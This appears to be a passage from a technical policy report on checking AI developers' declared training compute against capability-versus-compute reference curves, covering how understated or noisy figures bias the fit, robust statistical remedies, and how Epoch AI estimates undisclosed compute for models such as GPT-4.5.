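With the 3-fold rate, the model performs as if its developer had used eleven times the declared compute, which would give an inspector good reason to ask questions. With the 16-fold rate, the same model, with the same score and declaration, performs as if the developer had used less than half the declared compute, so an inspector would be more likely to suspect an overstated figure.

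The choice between these rates depends partly on what the inspector wants to find. MIRI's analysis measures catch-up, or how quickly later developers can match an existing capability with less compute, and it deliberately includes distilled models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* defends including them because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. This is reasonable for forecasting how fast a capability will spread, but an inspector who corrected the curve with such a rate would treat distillation as ordinary progress and could no longer use the residual to detect it. The rate that excludes distilled models suits the inspector better in principle, although developers often don't disclose whether a model is distilled.

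Some of the measured gain also comes from compute that models use after training. The MIRI analysis compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about an eleventh of the training compute. But it is a reasoning model and generated about 60 million tokens during the tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one.

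The yearly rates cannot provide an independent correction, because researchers calculate them from the same kind of compute figures as the curve. MIRI's analysis uses estimates from Epoch AI's database. An early version gave a rate of about 200-fold a year, which the author traced to wrong compute figures for a few models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. The method is especially sensitive to such errors because it uses the lowest compute at each level, so a figure that is much too low becomes the new record. Critics also objected that the results for individual score levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. When the author removed two models that one critic considered unusually inefficient, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer number.

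Epoch AI's literature review found estimates for pre-training with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and cites missing compute data as one of the main reasons for this wide range. Its author guesses that the rate is 10-fold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

False declarations could also raise the measured rate if developers understated their compute by a larger factor over time. Understating it by the same factor every year would not change the rate. Suppose developers declared true figures one year and half the true figures the next, while real efficiency rose 3-fold. Researchers would measure a 6-fold gain, and an inspector who corrected the curve by that amount would not detect the understatement.

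Even an accurate average rate might not suit every model, because better methods may not help small and large training runs equally. The Epoch AI review describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. If improvements of this kind continue, the curve becomes steeper as well as higher, and large models need a bigger correction than small ones. Mertens and colleagues' estimates of the slope rose from 0.64 to 0.80 between periods, but the increase was too uncertain to rule out chance.

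### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A curve that depends on one test also ages because models eventually answer nearly every question correctly, and the test can no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

log-odds of the score = benchmark slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty)

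When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The fit estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models link their benchmarks. The resulting capability scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so they could replace log-odds on the vertical axis of a reference curve.

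The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It scores only models with at least four benchmark results. New data can slightly shift a model's score even if the model's own results have not changed, so a regulator would have to record which edition of the index it used. Developers can also train specifically for popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models appear to over-perform.

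On 4 November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry published a revision that moves the index to a Bayesian model. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, the benefits are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian fit produces a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty, whereas the older method estimated the single best value. This would help an inspector judge whether a residual is larger than the uncertainty in the score. That uncertainty can be considerable. Epoch AI has put OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that five-point interval covers more than four months of progress at the frontier.

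The index improves only the curve's capability measure. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute data are much scarcer for closed models than for open ones, especially for recent releases.

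## What false and noisy declarations do to the curve

Errors in developers' compute figures can shift the whole curve, change its slope or pull its top end towards a few large models. A better capability scale does not correct these errors. An inspector can calculate the size of each effect from the equation of the curve.

The true curve is the straight line log-odds = a + b × log₁₀(training compute), but the inspector has only the recorded compute. If a developer understates its compute by a factor of k, the recorded logarithm is too low by log₁₀ k, so a tenfold understatement moves a model one unit to the left, whatever the model's size. The examples in this section use the slope of 0.79 from the 809-model regression and are illustrative arithmetic, not estimates of how often developers misstate their compute.

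### When every developer understates by the same factor

Suppose every developer divides its true compute by k before declaring it. The inspector then fits this line:

log-odds = (a + b × log₁₀ k) + b × log₁₀(declared compute)

If every developer understates training compute by the same factor k, the fitted slope b is unchanged and the constant rises by b × log₁₀ k. The curve moves left together with the models, so every residual stays the same. For example, if the true curve gives 69% at 10²⁵ FLOP and everyone understates tenfold, a model that used 10²⁵ FLOP appears at 10²⁴, and the fitted curve also gives 69% at 10²⁴. Adding more models would not reveal the understatement, because the data would look the same if all developers were honest and ten times as efficient.

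This can happen even if no developer lies, for example if they all leave out the same stage of training. Wu, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) call this a shared error in *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, a review of how medical researchers handle unreliable exposure data. Their example is an uncalibrated instrument that gives wrong readings for a whole group of people.

A shared understatement does harm when a regulator uses the curve to estimate the compute of an undeclared model, because the estimate is understated by the same factor. If every developer declared a tenth of its true compute, a model that took 3×10²⁵ FLOP, three times the European threshold, would appear to have taken 3×10²⁴, and the regulator would have no reason to pursue it. A newcomer that declared its compute honestly would seem to need ten times as much as everyone else to reach the same capability.

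### When only some developers misstate

Now suppose that 30% of developers understate their training compute tenfold and the others report theirs truthfully. Suppose also that each developer has the same number of models, and that models from the developers who understate are no larger or smaller than the rest.

A least-squares line always passes through the point where the score and the logarithm of recorded compute are both average. The scores are genuine, but 30% of the models are recorded at a tenth of their true compute, which lowers the average logarithm by 0.3. At its centre, the curve therefore understates the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2.

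A developer that understated its training compute tenfold should have a compute factor of 10, but the inspector sees only 5 because false declarations have already shifted the curve by a factor of 2. An honest developer of typical efficiency has a compute factor of one half, so it looks half as efficient as it is.

If developers understate training compute by a factor of k for a share p of the models, the curve shifts by a factor of k^p at its centre. Relative to the shifted curve, the models with understated compute show a factor of k^(1−p), and those with honestly declared compute show a factor of k^(−p).

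| Share of models understated tenfold | Shift of the curve | Apparent factor, understated model | Apparent factor, honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 7.9 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 7.9 | 1.3 | 0.13 |

Honest and understated models stay tenfold apart in every row, but the inspector no longer knows where honest models sit on the scale, so a fixed rule such as "investigate above 5" stops working. When half the models are understated, a typical violator no longer reaches 5. When 90% are understated, the honest 10% stand out most. The effect depends on the share of data points that are understated, not the share of developers.

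Overstatement has the opposite effect. If 30% of developers overstate their training compute tenfold, the curve drops, and honest developers at its centre look twice as efficient as they are. The exaggerators appear to get a fifth of the normal capability per FLOP instead of a tenth. An honest developer whose methods are three times as efficient as average would show a compute factor of 6. An inspector with a limit of 5 would then investigate that developer because its competitors had exaggerated.

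### Why efficiency and understatement look the same

A developer that always understates by the same factor creates a different problem. In a regression with developer effects, its models follow this equation:

log-odds = a + b × log₁₀(declared compute) + (developer effect + b × log₁₀ k)

The fit returns a single number for everything in the brackets. Converted into a compute factor, that number is the developer's true efficiency multiplied by k. Suppose the regression estimates that a company is 12 times as efficient as the baseline group. The company may be 12 times as efficient and declare all its compute, 6 times as efficient and declare half, or 1.2 times as efficient and declare a tenth. All three cases predict the same score for each of its models, so no amount of test results can distinguish them.

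The developer factors of Mertens and colleagues measure efficiency only if the compute figures behind them are right. They also depend on the figures for the baseline group. If the small developers in that group all understated their compute by half, every developer outside the group would look half as efficient as it is.

If the equation leaves out the developer effect, the excess shows up in the residuals, but the inspector still can't tell whether skill or a false figure caused it.

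Comparing a company's models with its own record detects occasional lying more easily than habitual lying. If a company understates the training compute of one of its ten models tenfold, the developer effect absorbs a tenth of the distortion, and the misreported model appears at 7.9 times the company's usual performance. If it understates nine of the ten, each misreported model appears at only 1.3 times the usual performance, and the accurately reported one at 0.13 times.

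### How random error flattens the slope

The errors described so far all lean in one direction. Random errors, which are as likely to be too high as too low, leave the centre of the curve in place but make its slope too shallow.

The slope that least squares returns is:

fitted slope = b × covariance(true, recorded) / variance(recorded)

Here "true" and "recorded" are the logarithms of compute. The variance measures how widely a quantity spreads, and the covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. An error that has nothing to do with the true value widens the spread of the recorded figures but adds nothing to the covariance, which leaves:

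fitted slope = b × variance(true) / (variance(true) + variance(error))

Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, call this fraction the attenuation factor. The line flattens because many of the highest recorded compute figures are too high. Those models score lower than expected for their recorded compute, which pulls the right end of the line down. Similarly, many of the lowest figures are too low, which pulls the left end up.

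The confidence grades in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of its model database documentation, indicate the rough size of the effect. They stand for 90% intervals of about 3-fold, 10-fold and 31-fold in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, their standard deviations are about 0.30, 0.61 and 0.91 orders of magnitude. True compute in this example has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, close to the 0.95 implied by the 1,321-fold range in the 809-model data.

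| Grade of every figure in the curve | Attenuation factor | Fitted slope (true slope 0.79) | Reading for a true compute factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (3-fold) | 0.92 | 0.72 | 12 |
| Likely (10-fold) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 23 |
| Speculative (31-fold) | 0.55 | 0.43 | 67 |

The last column applies to a model at the centre of the curve, where the height is still right. The model's residual is therefore correct, but the inspector divides it by a slope that is too small and so exaggerates the compute factor.

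The curve's height is also wrong away from the centre. Suppose the curve is built from "Likely" figures, and an average model's compute is accurately declared as 100 times the typical value. The flattened curve predicts too low a score for this model, so the inspector calculates a compute factor of 5.5. For an average model accurately declared at a hundredth of the typical compute, the factor is 0.18. Noise in the curve therefore makes honestly declared large models look suspicious, and large models are the ones regulators care about.

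This last error disappears if the inspected model's own figure is as noisy as the rest. A very high recorded figure is then probably an overestimate, and the flattened line correctly accounts for this when predicting the score. But a regulator would often compare a figure from a legal notification, which should be accurate to within 30%, with a curve built from rougher estimates, and the flattened line would then be the wrong one to use.

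Deliberate misstatement by some developers also adds noise. In the example where 30% of developers understate their compute tenfold, the variance of the error is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1², or 0.21, so the fitted slope falls to 0.65. An inspector who used that slope would estimate the violator's factor as 7 instead of 5. This is closer to the true 10 only because one error partly offsets the other.

Adding developer and period effects to the regression flattens the curve further. As Jerzak and Jessee explain, the formula then includes only the variance in true compute that the other terms do not explain, while the error variance stays the same. If developer and period account for half the variance in true compute, the three attenuation factors fall to 0.84, 0.57 and 0.38.

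The part of the compute effect that the slope loses can reappear in the other terms. Suppose one developer's models are on average ten times as large as everyone else's and the attenuation factor is 0.57. Converting that developer's effect to compute with the true slope makes it look 2.7 times as efficient as the others, even if it has no real advantage. Newer models are also usually larger, so noisy compute figures can make some of the benefit of scale look like algorithmic progress.

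Medical research shows that the flattening can be large even when the data look good. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* (Butland, Armstrong and colleagues, 2013) simulated a study of air pollution and deaths that used pollution levels from an atmospheric model instead of local measurements. In the real data behind the simulation, the model's figures had average correlations of 0.61 to 0.76 with monitoring-station readings, yet the simulated study underestimated the effect on deaths by 19% to 54%.

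Noise may also partly explain why the 809-model study found a shallower slope among major developers' larger models, whose compute figures are probably the least accurate. The benefits of compute may really diminish at that level, and the fit alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Best guesses and strategic figures

The attenuation formula assumes that the recorded figure scatters around the true one. In many outside estimates, the true values scatter around the recorded one instead. This can happen when an analyst who doesn't know a model's exact training time enters the most plausible value for a company of that size. Statisticians call this Berkson error, which Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022) define in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* as a true value that equals the estimate plus a random error independent of the estimate.

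Berkson error does not flatten a straight line, because the covariance between the true and recorded values equals the variance of the recorded values, making the fraction in the slope formula 1. It does add scatter around the line, as *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) illustrates with simulated data.

Suppose the typical model took 10²⁴ FLOP, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and a "Likely" calculation for one model gives 10²⁶. An analyst who enters 10²⁶ contributes to the flattening. Very large models are rare, so the calculation is more likely to be too high than too low. Multiplying its distance from the average, in orders of magnitude, by the attenuation factor of 0.73 gives a best guess of 10^(24 + 0.73 × 2), or about 2.9×10²⁵. If every analyst entered best guesses like this, the fitted slope would be right.

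Developers may also report best guesses. Hyslop and Imbens (2000) point out in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* that people who know they are uncertain about a value may give their best estimate when asked for it. A company that forecasts its compute before a training run has this kind of uncertainty.

Real databases probably contain both kinds of error. Epoch AI fills in an unknown utilisation from comparable models of the same period, which is close to a best guess, but its other inputs may contain ordinary noise. Butland and colleagues note that a mixture of the two still flattens the slope. Boe and colleagues set out two conditions that best guesses must also meet. First, the errors must be unrelated to the other terms in the regression, so guesses that are always too low for one developer would distort that developer's effect. Second, the guess must carry no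 information about the outcome beyond what true compute and those other terms provide, which rules out guesses based on the model's own test scores.

Strategic misstatement can make the slope too steep. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025), which compares survey answers with administrative records, notes that errors negatively correlated with the true value can push the estimate upwards. Developers would produce such errors if those with the most compute understated it most. Suppose every developer above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold reports a figure halfway between the threshold and its true compute on a logarithmic scale, so that 10²⁷ becomes 10²⁶ and 10²⁶ becomes 3.2×10²⁵. The recorded range above the threshold shrinks by half, and the slope there doubles to 1.58. A residual of 0.79 then gives a compute factor of 3.2 instead of 10.

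An inspector who assumed that all errors were random noise would correct this slope upwards, when it is already too steep.

### How a few large models can hide their own errors

Least squares gives a model more influence the further its compute lies from the average. Statisticians call this influence leverage. For a curve with one explanatory variable it is:

leverage = 1/n + (distance from the average)² / (sum of all squared distances)

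Here n is the number of models. A leverage of 0.3 means that if one model's score rises by one unit, the curve at that point rises by 0.3 units.

A hypothetical curve is built from 20 models. Six have a recorded compute of 10²² FLOP, six have 10²³, six have 10²⁴, and two have 10²⁶. The two largest make up a tenth of the data, but each has a leverage of 0.31. If both their capability scores change by the same amount, the curve at 10²⁶ moves by 62% of that amount.

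Suppose the two large models really took 10²⁷ FLOP and the other 18 figures are true. With no other scatter, each large model should show a compute factor of 10. The inspector sees 2.4, because including the two models in the fit raises the curve. If the inspector removes one, refits the curve and tests the removed model against it, the factor rises only to 3.6, because the other model's false figure still raises the curve. The inspector gets the full factor of 10 only by removing both models before refitting.

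Here each false figure hides the other, an effect known as masking. The most harmful data points can pull the fit so far towards themselves that it describes them well, and checks that remove one point at a time then fail. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008) observe in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* that many people find masking paradoxical because they expect bad data points to stick out.

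In *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) plot the light intensity of 47 stars in a cluster against surface temperature. Most of the stars lie along a rising line, but four giant stars far from the rest reverse the slope of the least-squares fit. The giants' residuals from that fit are no larger than those of some ordinary stars, so an astronomer who looked only at residuals would miss them.

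Accurate points can also look like outliers, an effect Rousseeuw and Hubert call swamping. In the 20-model example, the false figures steepen the curve and raise its top end. An honest developer that released a third model that actually used 10²⁶ FLOP in training would look inefficient by comparison.

### What statistical remedies can and cannot repair

A leave-one-developer-out fit excludes the models of the developer under inspection, so that developer can't pull the curve towards them. In the 20-model example, this fit restores the full factor of 10 if both large models belong to one company, but gives a factor of 3.6 if they belong to two companies that both understate their compute.

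The method does little against widespread misstatement. Suppose ten developers have equal numbers of models and three understate their compute tenfold. Leaving out the violator under inspection still leaves two who understate among the other nine, so the violator's factor rises only from 5 to 6. An honest developer's factor falls slightly, to 0.46, because three of the other nine understate. The method also can't detect misstatement by a factor that everyone shares, separate skill from understatement, or correct the flattening caused by random error.

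Removing models can also leave the top of the curve without data. When the inspector removes the two large models in the example, the remaining 18 stop at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the curve must be extrapolated a hundredfold to reach 10²⁶. If model effects are as widely scattered as in the 809-model study, an honestly declared model at 10²⁶ would have to exceed the prediction by a factor of about 49 to be two standard deviations above it.

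Robust regression is designed to fit most of the data and ignore the rest. One version, least trimmed squares, finds the line that minimizes the sum of squared residuals over a chosen number of models, for example the best-fitting half. In the astronomical example, this line follows the ordinary stars and leaves the four giants with large residuals. The method would also expose the two false figures in the 20-model example.

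The strength of such a method is measured by its breakdown value, the smallest share of bad data that can make its result arbitrarily wrong. This is practically zero for the average of a large dataset and about 50% for the median. Least trimmed squares can also reach 50%, but for a related method Hubert and colleagues typically use three quarters of the data, which lowers the breakdown value to 25%. With that setting, 30% of developers acting together could make the curve arbitrarily wrong.

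A high breakdown value protects against extreme errors, but moderate ones can still shift the curve. If developers understated compute tenfold for 30% of models, and all models were otherwise equally efficient, a curve through the median would ignore the false figures. But with the scatter found in the 809-model study, honest and understated figures overlap so much that the median curve shifts by a factor of 1.8, compared with 2 for least squares. If most developers understate their compute, a robust fit follows the false figures and marks the honest ones as outliers.

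Not all outliers are errors. The giant stars are correct observations of a different kind of star, and a frontier model with a new training method may be a correct observation of a different kind of model. According to *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009), corrections for masking can also delete good points that lie far from the rest. On a compute curve, those could be the few models at the top whose developers declared their compute honestly.

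Random noise calls for a third type of remedy, an errors-in-variables model, which estimates the flattening and reverses it. In the simplest case, the inspector divides the fitted slope by the attenuation factor, which requires knowing how large the errors are. For a fitted slope of 0.58, the corrected slope is 0.63 if all the figures merit the "Confident" grade, 0.79 if they merit "Likely", and 1.06 if they merit "Speculative". *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* covers this situation, in which researchers have no accurate measurements and must assume the size of the error.

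Accurate measurements for some of the models would replace that assumption. In regression calibration, which Boe and colleagues describe, researchers use a subgroup with reliable values to learn how recorded figures relate to true ones. They then replace every recorded figure with the best guess of the true value, which turns ordinary noise into Berkson error. The subgroup should come from the same population as the rest, so a calibration based on audited models from cooperative companies might not apply to a company hiding a training run.

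Two independent measurements of each model's compute can also correct the slope, even if both are noisy. The inspector divides the covariance between score and the second measurement by the covariance between the two measurements, which removes the errors that the measurements do not share. Parameter counts and GPU-hours could serve as the pair, since each gives its own estimate of compute, but a developer that supplies both can falsify them consistently, so that their errors are no longer independent. Hyslop and Imbens also show that this type of correction can introduce bias when the recorded figures are best guesses.

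None of these models can detect an error common to all the data. For shared errors, Wu and colleagues recommend other methods, based on simulations that draw one common error for a whole group and a separate error for each member. An inspector could use this approach to draw many possible understatement factors for each developer and fit a curve to each draw. The spread of the curves would give a margin of error that accounts for possible understatement. But the inspector would have to assume the range of possible factors, because the scores contain no information about it.

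### How these biases compare with ordinary scatter

If the model effects in the 809-model study roughly follow a bell curve, the 41-fold gap between their 90th and 10th percentiles implies a standard deviation of log₁₀(41) / 2.56, or 0.63 orders of magnitude. An alarm set two standard deviations above the curve would go off at a compute factor of about 18.

Most distortions at the centre of the curve are smaller than that. A shift by a factor of 2 is less than half a standard deviation, so a single model's efficiency usually matters more than other developers' misstatements, although the shift still changes how often the alarm goes off.

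| Figures behind the curve | Honest models that trigger the alarm | Tenfold understaters that trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 2.3% | 34% |
| 30% understated tenfold | 0.7% | 19% |
| 30% overstated tenfold | 6.4% | 53% |

Even if every declaration behind the curve were honest, about two thirds of developers who understated their compute tenfold would escape detection. Better compute records would help only a little. Part of the measured scatter comes from errors in the compute figures, but if those were best-guess errors of the "Confident" size, removing them all would lower the alarm threshold only from 18-fold to about 13-fold. The rest of the scatter reflects real differences between models.

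Averaging over several models reduces the scatter. For ten independently trained models from one developer, two standard deviations of the average correspond to a factor of only 2.5 in compute, so if the developer consistently understated compute tenfold, the models would obviously score above the curve. But a skilled developer's models also score consistently above the curve, and collecting more scores cannot separate the two explanations. To separate them, the inspector needs a compute figure that does not come from the developer.

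## How outside analysts estimate undisclosed compute

Most leading developers do not publish their training compute, so researchers fill the gaps with estimates by outside analysts. An inspector who distrusts developers' declarations would have trouble building the whole reference curve from these estimates, because their accuracy varies greatly and analysts calculate some of them from the model's own benchmark scores. Fitting a curve to those figures is partly circular, since the compute values already depend on the capability they are supposed to predict.

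### Four ways to reach a figure

Epoch AI's analysts enter the developer's own training-compute figure in their database if there is one. Otherwise, they calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. If those details are missing, they estimate compute from the chips used and the training time, which is usually less accurate because they have to assume what fraction of the chips' peak performance the training run achieved. They use benchmark scores only when none of these methods is possible.

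Epoch AI's analysts demonstrate the counting method on the original Transformer of 2017. Going layer by layer, they find that a forward pass takes 3.1×10⁸ FLOP per token. The backward pass takes twice as much, and the model's developers trained it on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, so the total is:

3 × 3.1×10⁸ × 300,000 × 25,000 = 7.0×10¹⁸ FLOP

The shortcut of six operations per parameter per token would give 9.6×10¹⁸ FLOP for the model's 213 million parameters. That is 37% more, mainly because the shortcut also counts the tables that turn words into numbers, which contain many parameters but need almost no computation. These tables make up a much smaller share of the parameters in large modern models, so the shortcut is more accurate for them.

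ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI presented in 2020, shows how the hardware method works. OpenAI wrote that it had trained a version called iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work that one Nvidia V100 chip does in 2,500 days. It did not give the number format, which matters because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. Epoch AI's analysts assumed 16-bit numbers, as they would expect of a large company in 2020, which gives a peak speed of 1.25×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. They also assumed a utilisation of 30%:

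2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25×10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1×10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the chip type and the chip-days. If utilisation was really 50%, the total would be 1.35×10²² FLOP. An unknown number format can matter more. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, said they trained it for a week on one V100 but did not say which format they used. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four.

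For the largest models, Epoch AI's analysts seldom rely on a total that the developer stated. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, with a justification for each. They sort as follows:

| Basis of the figure | Models |
|---|---|
| Training compute stated by the developer | 1 |
| Parameters and training data | 7 |
| Hardware, cost or comparison with another model | 8 |
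| Benchmark scores, alone or with other evidence | 9 |
| No figure, but probably above 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 |

Inflection-2, from the American start-up Inflection, is the only entry whose figure Epoch AI attributes to a direct statement by the developer. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided a known training cost by the price that a cloud company charged for chips. It compared the video generators Sora and Veo with Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Users preferred the output of Sora and Veo 2, and OpenAI and Google had more computing resources, so Epoch AI concluded that the models' training had probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

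These figures also follow Epoch AI's counting rules. The database includes the compute of any pretrained model that the developer built on, but lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The EU threshold covers both, so anyone comparing the database with a notification to the Commission has to check that the two figures cover the same stages of training.

### What the confidence grades mean

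Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by how much the analysts had to assume. The grades are "Confident" (a 3-fold margin), "Likely" (10-fold) and "Speculative" (31-fold). An estimate is "Confident" if the developer reported the details or if the analysts had to guess only the utilisation, since this is typically between 30% and 50% for language models. An ambiguity such as MedBERT's unknown number format can lower the grade to "Likely". "Speculative" estimates rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported quantities such as hardware and training time.

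Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate. OpenAI disclosed neither the chips nor the training time, so the analysts relied on second-hand reports of both. They estimated 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, with a 31-fold margin in either direction, which gives a range of 6.8×10²³ to 6.5×10²⁶. In a table from August 2026, Epoch AI gives the same estimate but grades it "Likely", which narrows the range to 2.1×10²⁴ to 2.1×10²⁶. Both ranges include the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

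When Epoch AI grades a compute estimate "Likely", an analyst can be 95% sure that the model crossed 10²⁵ FLOP only if the estimate is at least 10²⁶. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, has this grade and is 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. A regulator can't tell from this estimate which side of the threshold the model falls on.

The grades are also easy to misread because Epoch AI assigns one grade to compute, parameters and dataset size together, based on the least certain of these values. If the compute field is empty, the grade must refer to something else. For example, the August 2026 table marks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as "Confident" but gives no compute figure.

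### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

When Epoch AI's analysts know too little about a model's design, data and hardware, they estimate its compute from its test results, using a reference curve to find the amount of compute that corresponds to its score. This report calls such an estimate score-imputed compute.

Analysts collect the benchmark scores of models with known training compute. For each benchmark, they fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off near the maximum score, to scores plotted against compute. To estimate another model's undisclosed compute, they find its score on each curve and read off the corresponding compute. They take the median of the estimates from all available benchmarks and combine it with other information, such as how many chips the developer had.

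The choice of reference models strongly affects the estimates. For the leading models of 2024, the analysts kept only reference models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because they expected companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be at least that efficient. Including less efficient models would have lowered the curve and raised every estimate.

To test the method, the analysts removed models with known compute from the reference set and estimated that compute from the models' scores. For the last three rows, they removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

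| Model removed | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10²⁴ | 4.6×10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0×10²⁴ | 3.4×10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10²⁴ | 1.5×10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10²⁵ | 2.6×10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2×10²³ | 3.5×10²³ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3×10²⁴ | 2.0×10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8×10²⁵ | 4.6×10²⁵ | 1.2 |

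The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven were too high. Of the five estimates for models below the European threshold, two were above it.

An average error of 2.2 is surprisingly small, given how widely residuals vary in the 809-model study. Using several benchmarks probably helps. But the analysts had chosen the reference models for being efficient, so the test left out inefficient models, for which the method should work worst. The test also covered only three developers, all of which release their models' weights, while the method is meant for closed models. The compute figures it used as the true values were the ones those developers had published.

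Epoch AI limits the method to a narrow group of models. It excludes reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on the computation they do while answering. It also excluded Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and better techniques would have made its compute look larger than it was.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is the better model. An analyst who ranked the two models' compute by their scores would therefore get the order wrong. OpenAI appears to have concentrated on reasoning training, which Epoch AI roughly estimates can replace about nine tenths of the pre-training compute at equal performance.

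### Conflicting figures for GPT-4.5

OpenAI did not say how large GPT-4.5 was when it released the model in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders have since published figures that differ by a factor of about 60.

The lowest estimate, 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, is in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list and is based on benchmark scores. For an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI instead used evidence about the hardware, estimating that OpenAI had trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 30% to 50% utilisation, that amounts to between 9×10²⁵ and 7×10²⁶ FLOP, so even the low end exceeds the score-based estimate. The August 2026 table gives 3.8×10²⁶ FLOP, about six times the score-based estimate, and grades it "Likely".

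Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used 10^27.6, or about 4×10²⁷, FLOP of training compute. That is ten times Epoch AI's current figure for the model and eight times the 5×10²⁶ FLOP it estimates for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 had Epoch AI's largest estimate for any model in September 2025, and Epoch AI's July 2026 summary still listed it as the largest known training run. At 50% utilisation, 100,000 H100 chips would need about two and a half years to perform 4×10²⁷ operations.

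The study's figures for large closed models come from LifeArchitect.ai, the website of Alan D. Thompson. Thompson estimates the parameter count, then multiplies it by an assumed number of tokens per parameter to get a first figure for the training data. The parameter formula multiplies parameters by tokens, so an error in the parameter count enters twice. Thompson's estimate for o1, about 200 billion parameters, matches one by Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who cautioned that it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. With Thompson's method, that would make the compute wrong by a factor of four.

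Mixture-of-experts models can add another large error because, as Thompson points out, their total and active parameters can differ by a factor of ten. If GPT-4.5 is such a model and the calculation used all its parameters, this alone could explain the gap between the two current figures. OpenAI has not published the details needed to check this.

Estimates for GPT-5 have a similar spread. The LifeArchitect.ai page *GPT-5* gives roughly 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters and 114 trillion tokens, which would mean 2×10²⁶ to 2×10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate, which it labels "Speculative", is 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP, so the two sources differ by a factor of 3 to 31.

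Whether GPT-4.5 performs better than its compute predicts depends on which compute figure is used. The model scored 84.6% on MMLU-Pro after adjustment for lucky guesses, or 1.70 in log-odds. The table applies the equation fitted to 809 models, including its period and developer effects, to each compute figure.

| Figure for GPT-4.5 | Training compute (FLOP) | Residual | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
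| Epoch AI, from benchmark scores | 6.4×10²⁵ | +0.95 | 16 |
| Epoch AI, August 2026 | 3.8×10²⁶ | +0.34 | 2.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 4.0×10²⁷ | −0.47 | 0.25 |

With the study's own figure, GPT-4.5 performs as if OpenAI had used a quarter of the recorded compute. With Epoch AI's current figure, it performs as if OpenAI had used almost three times as much. An inspector who left out the developer effect would get factors about ten times higher in every row, or 165, 28 and 2.7. An alarm set at 18, two standard deviations above the curve, would go off for the two Epoch AI figures and stay silent for the other. (These calculations keep the study's coefficients fixed. A new fit with a different figure would change them somewhat, especially the effect for OpenAI, which has few models in the data.)

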